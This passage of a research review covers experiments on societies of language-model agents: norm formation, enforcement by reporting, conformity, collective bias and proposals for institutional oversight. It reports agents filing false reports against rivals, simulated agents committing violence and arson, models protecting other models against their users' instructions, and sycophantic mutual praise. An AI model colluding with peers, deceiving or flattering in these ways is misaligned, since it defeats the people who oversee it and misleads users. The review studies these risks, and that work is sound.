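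An explicit rule may be more reliable than informal influence. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents fishing from a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. In some groups, agents could see how well others were doing and imitate the successful ones, while in others they voted on a common rule. Groups with imitation alone lasted 17.6 rounds on average, compared with 16.2 for groups with neither. Imitation can backfire because the agent with the best catch today may be the one who is overfishing. With voting alone, groups that started with selfish instructions lasted 38.2 rounds, but GPT-4o groups that relied on voting lasted only 16.7. The cocktail party had no vote, so any norm there had to arise informally.

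Giving agents the power to remove one another is risky because harmful agents can use it too. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied systems in which agents could report rule-breakers. When a single report was enough for removal, harmful agents filed false reports against their competitors. In two of three simulated settings, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as harmful ones. The system worked better when the researchers tracked each agent's reliability and increased the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best design halved the rate of wrongful removals while catching harmful agents just as often.

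Ye and Steinhardt provide the most encouraging evidence that agents can help regulate one another. But they wrote the norms and designed the enforcement themselves, which is the kind of work Lai and colleagues hoped free-formed collectives would reduce.

### Behaviour in mixed company

An agent's good behaviour may also depend on which other agents are present. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days, all with the same rules against theft, violence and arson. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town, the agents committed no crimes and all survived. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents turned to violence and arson, and all ten were dead within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash agents all survived but kept committing crimes to the end. In a town that mixed these three models with GPT-5-mini, only three agents survived, and agents behaved differently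 than they did in towns where every agent ran on their own model.

The peaceful Claude town is weak evidence of resistance to harm, because it contained no harmful agent. Its members also cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour of proposals, so they might not block a bad one. The mixed town is more relevant. Crimes there rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but a shrinking population would also commit fewer crimes. The detailed figures come from one run per town, although the researchers report broadly similar results from repeated runs.

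Agents may also avoid acting against one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, Potter, Song and others found that models may protect other models, especially cooperative ones, even when this goes against their users' instructions. If agents are supposed to police one another, the friendly relationships that Lai and colleagues count on to sustain norms could also discourage them from reporting each other.

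## What risks do the authors see, and who would oversee such collectives?

Lai and colleagues think free-formed collectives could be unsafe. Most of the risks they name come from agents taking on the behaviour of the agents they talk to, which is also the process the authors hope will bring the benefits.

### How a collective could go wrong

If a collective develops no norms against harmful behaviour, toxic agents could become the majority or take central positions. Once they are the majority, most conversations involve at least one of them. Toxic agents in central positions can do harm even as a minority because they talk to so many others. Lai and colleagues also warn that betrayal by a trusted member would do more damage than the same act by an outsider, as it does among people. Their public goods game did not test this, since the free rider was a newcomer.

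Another risk depends on the shape of the network. News can spread through a single contact, but people often take up a demanding or risky behaviour only after several others have done so, which sociologists call complex contagion. Suppose an agent adopts a bad habit only after two of its partners have. A single link between two clusters can then carry a rumour but not the habit, because the agent at the far end sees only one example. Within a cluster, the habit can spread quickly because an agent's partners also talk to one another. Clusters might therefore keep a harmful behaviour from spreading more widely but make it harder to remove where it has taken hold. The infection experiments could not detect this because each player met one bad example once, and an agent that keeps cooperating after meeting one free rider might stop after the third.

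Clusters can also become echo chambers. Language models have biases about gender, language and politics, and they sometimes hallucinate, stating falsehoods as fact. An agent that receives the same falsehood from several others may treat the repetition as confirmation, and an influential agent can spread it further. Lai and colleagues suggest that conversation might instead make agents less biased, since contact with different groups tends to reduce prejudice among people.

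The authors also worry that, by continually adjusting to feedback, a collective could develop its own goals, some of which conflict with human ones. The last risk they describe is that people could spread an agent's errors. An agent invents a fact, a person believes it and posts it online, and developers later train new models on the post. Those models then repeat the error to other people. By then the claim looks like human testimony, and shutting down the original agent would not remove it.

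### Trained positivity

Lai and colleagues analysed the sentiment of their simulated conversations and found them uniformly positive and even sycophantic, which they attribute to the models' training. In the conversation between L3 and L5, for example, L3 warns that AI might try to improve human life by removing suffering that people find meaningful. L5 calls this insightful and restates it, and L3 then praises the restatement. When L3 proposes regular forums on AI ethics, L5 agrees at once, and neither asks who would attend or what the forums would decide.

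The authors say that constant positivity makes communication less efficient, and they cite research in which conflict helped human organisations innovate. They leave open whether developers should enforce niceness through training or let it develop through trusted relationships. The choice affects safety as well as creativity, because agents that praise everything they hear are unlikely to correct a false belief.

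### Mixed models and human oversight

Lai and colleagues want researchers to try collectives that combine models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Llama. Differences in training might broaden the agents' perspectives but also give them conflicting values. The authors ask whether agents would be biased against unfamiliar models, whether they would deceive one another, and whether any gain in creativity would be worth the loss of trust.

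The authors also want to keep people involved. Agents would learn from human feedback as well as from one another, and researchers would design interventions for the whole collective, much as policymakers do for a society. The bridged pairs in the writing task are a small example of such an intervention. The authors do not say who would supervise a collective, what that person would monitor, or when they could stop it.

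### Shared conventions and hidden biases

Later experiments study some of these risks in isolation. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses a "naming game" in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games and does not know that it belongs to a group. When 24 agents had ten letters to choose from, populations using three of the four models settled on a single letter within 15 rounds.

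The groups favoured some letters even when individual agents did not. Offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By the third game, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. The increase came from how the model responded to mixed results. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. As more agents chose M, it became the safer choice for the other agents.

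Safety tests on single agents would miss this kind of bias. The result also counts against the hope that conversation will make agents less biased. However, a preference for a letter is very different from a prejudice, and these agents were copies rather than members of different groups.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share needed to convert the other agents ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter, so a designer cannot rely on one safe limit for hostile agents. The agents were paired at random, so the experiment did not test whether clusters would help.

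In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction could even make a group settle on the word its members individually disfavoured. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became virtually certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, according to a summary by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen.

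### Following the majority

Agents can also converge without any reward for agreeing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless options. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's choice and asked it to choose again, with no memory of earlier rounds. If *m* is the share holding the first option minus the share holding the second, the probability of choosing the first was close to

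*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

The "majority force" *β* measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At *β* = 0, it chooses between two options at random. At *β* = 2, a model facing a 60–40 split picks the more popular option 69 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow. For most models, *β* fell as groups grew, while the force needed for full agreement rose. The estimated limit on the size of a group that could reach full agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested.

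*Science Advances* published the final version in 2026. De Marzo told Öz that the results show only a basic ingredient of cooperation (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026). The agents did not talk, divide up work or face a question with a right answer.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), the options were political and social opinions, and models often favoured one of them. The researchers added this bias, *h*, to the formula by replacing *m* with *m* + *h*. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent that sees 90 per cent of the group choosing the other option will choose the one its model favours only about 6 per cent of the time. The minority then shrinks further, and the group keeps the majority opinion.

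This makes a toxic majority more worrying, because its influence can persist after it is gone. In one test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group changed sides and did not change back after the 35 had left. When the topic was renewable energy, however, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues describe the threat as coming from small numbers of agents, but 35 is a large number to add to a group of 50. They also call a group "misaligned" when it departs from the opinion it would reach from an even split, which need not be harmful. Still, the conformity that Lai and colleagues rely on to preserve good norms could also preserve bad ones.

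Agents do not always adopt one another's errors. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their answers. On mathematics questions, discussion improved accuracy, and agents with the correct answer had the most influence. On political statements, discussion often moved groups politically to the right. Echo chambers may therefore be a greater danger where agents cannot check an answer.

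### Small changes and group decisions

Groups can also be unpredictable. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy problems for 20 rounds and choose among three options. With Qwen2.5-7B, they removed all randomness, so repeating a run gave exactly the same result. They then reworded or reformatted each problem without changing its meaning. The discussions diverged and often ended in different decisions. Agents judging alone were usually less sensitive to the wording, so discussion seems to have magnified small differences.

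The researchers also repeated identical runs with commercial models, whose outputs vary slightly even at their least random setting. They measured the average distance between the committees' preferences at each round and estimated how fast it grew. On one health problem, the fitted rates imply that between rounds 3 and 20 this distance grew about 1.5-fold for copies of GPT-4.1-mini without roles and fivefold for mixed models without roles. Assigning roles roughly halved the growth rate for the mixed committee but more than doubled it for the copies. Mixing models therefore has a drawback that Lai and colleagues did not anticipate, but it depends on how the group is organised.

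Showing each agent fewer past arguments also reduced the drift. The study had no correct answers to compare decisions with, so it cannot show that unstable committees decide worse. Its results do show that an overseer who reads one sensible discussion cannot assume that slightly different wording would have led to the same decision.

### Interaction without influence

These experiments all showed the model other agents' choices or arguments directly. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million registered accounts, is closer to the open setting that Lai and colleagues expected. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) analysed its posts in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* and found that the average content soon stabilised while individual posts remained varied. Agents barely adapted to feedback or to those they interacted with, and no agent kept its influence for long,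 a pattern the researchers call "interaction without influence".

The finding is reassuring about echo chambers and powerful central agents but discouraging for cross-programming, which requires agents to change one another. The two settings differ, though. At the cocktail party, whole conversations stayed in each agent's context, whereas Li and colleagues attribute Moltbook's lack of consensus to the absence of a shared social memory. Their study shows that putting many agents in contact is not enough to make them a society, but it cannot show what would happen if the agents remembered more, because it was observational. The agents differed in their models and initial instructions, and nobody assigned them partners at random.

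### From informal norms to institutions

Evans's work in 2026 moved toward more deliberate design. In January, he and nine others wrote *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026). The term "interactionist" comes from a debate in psychology over whether character or circumstances explain what people do. Interactionists study how the two combine. For AI agents, that means distinguishing the effects of a model's training from the effects of being in a group.

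Ferrarotti and colleagues want to use causal inference to trace how a behaviour arises, and information theory to measure how it spreads. They also call for a "sociology of machines" that does not assume agents behave like people. The researchers pair each benefit of interaction with a risk. For instance, if agents learn faster from one another, they can also pick up harmful behaviour faster, and it becomes harder to establish who is responsible.

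The same month, Evans, Kim and Lai returned to the value of disagreement in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). They and their colleagues compared models trained to reason before answering with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text was 34.5 percentage points more likely to include questions and answers than DeepSeek-V3's, after adjusting for length, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. When the researchers trained small models with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting, the models began to question themselves and consider other views without being told to.

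Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought" and contrast it with agreeable exchanges that leave errors unchallenged. Some of this disagreement would have helped L3 and L5. But the "society" is one model writing one text, in which another model identified the different voices. The study supports argument as a way of reasoning, but it does not show that separate agents will argue if left to themselves.

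The largest change came in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science* by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026). They expect the next major advance in intelligence to come from societies of people and AI agents rather than from a single superintelligent machine. They argue that the main alignment method, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, resembles a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, with digital equivalents of courts, markets and bureaucracies. A court works because the judge, lawyer and jury have defined roles that stay the same regardless of who fills them.

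The authors propose that governments use AI systems with different values to check one another and private companies' AI systems. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might review the executive branch's risk assessments. People would hold some of these roles, and no person or AI system would regulate itself.

In 2024, Lai and colleagues gave agents no roles and hoped that trust would produce norms. An institution's rules can bind a newcomer who has never met the other members, and another office can intervene if a trusted member betrays the group. Institutions require more design work, because someone has to write the rules, choose each system's values and decide who can overrule whom.

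Evans and colleagues report no trial of such an institution, and its checks would work only if the auditors were independent. An auditor built on the same model as a hiring system might share its blind spots or protect it, as Potter's work on peer-preservation suggests. Auditors that see one another's verdicts might also follow the majority. The essay does not say which decisions a person must make.

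In a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme questioned the essay's optimism, though he calls Evans and his colleagues role models. He argues that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and that the two may now be in balance. If so, AI trained on human knowledge might face the same "wall of stupidity". He would rather researchers find out which account is right before going further, and he distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. The essay's three authors all list an affiliation with Google.

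Holme offers no evidence for his conjecture, and checks and balances are partly a remedy for collective stupidity. His doubts about comparing AI with human society are harder to answer. Human courts depend on people who have reputations to lose and can be punished, but even Evans and colleagues describe agents that can copy themselves and split in two. An institution for such agents would need another way to hold them responsible.
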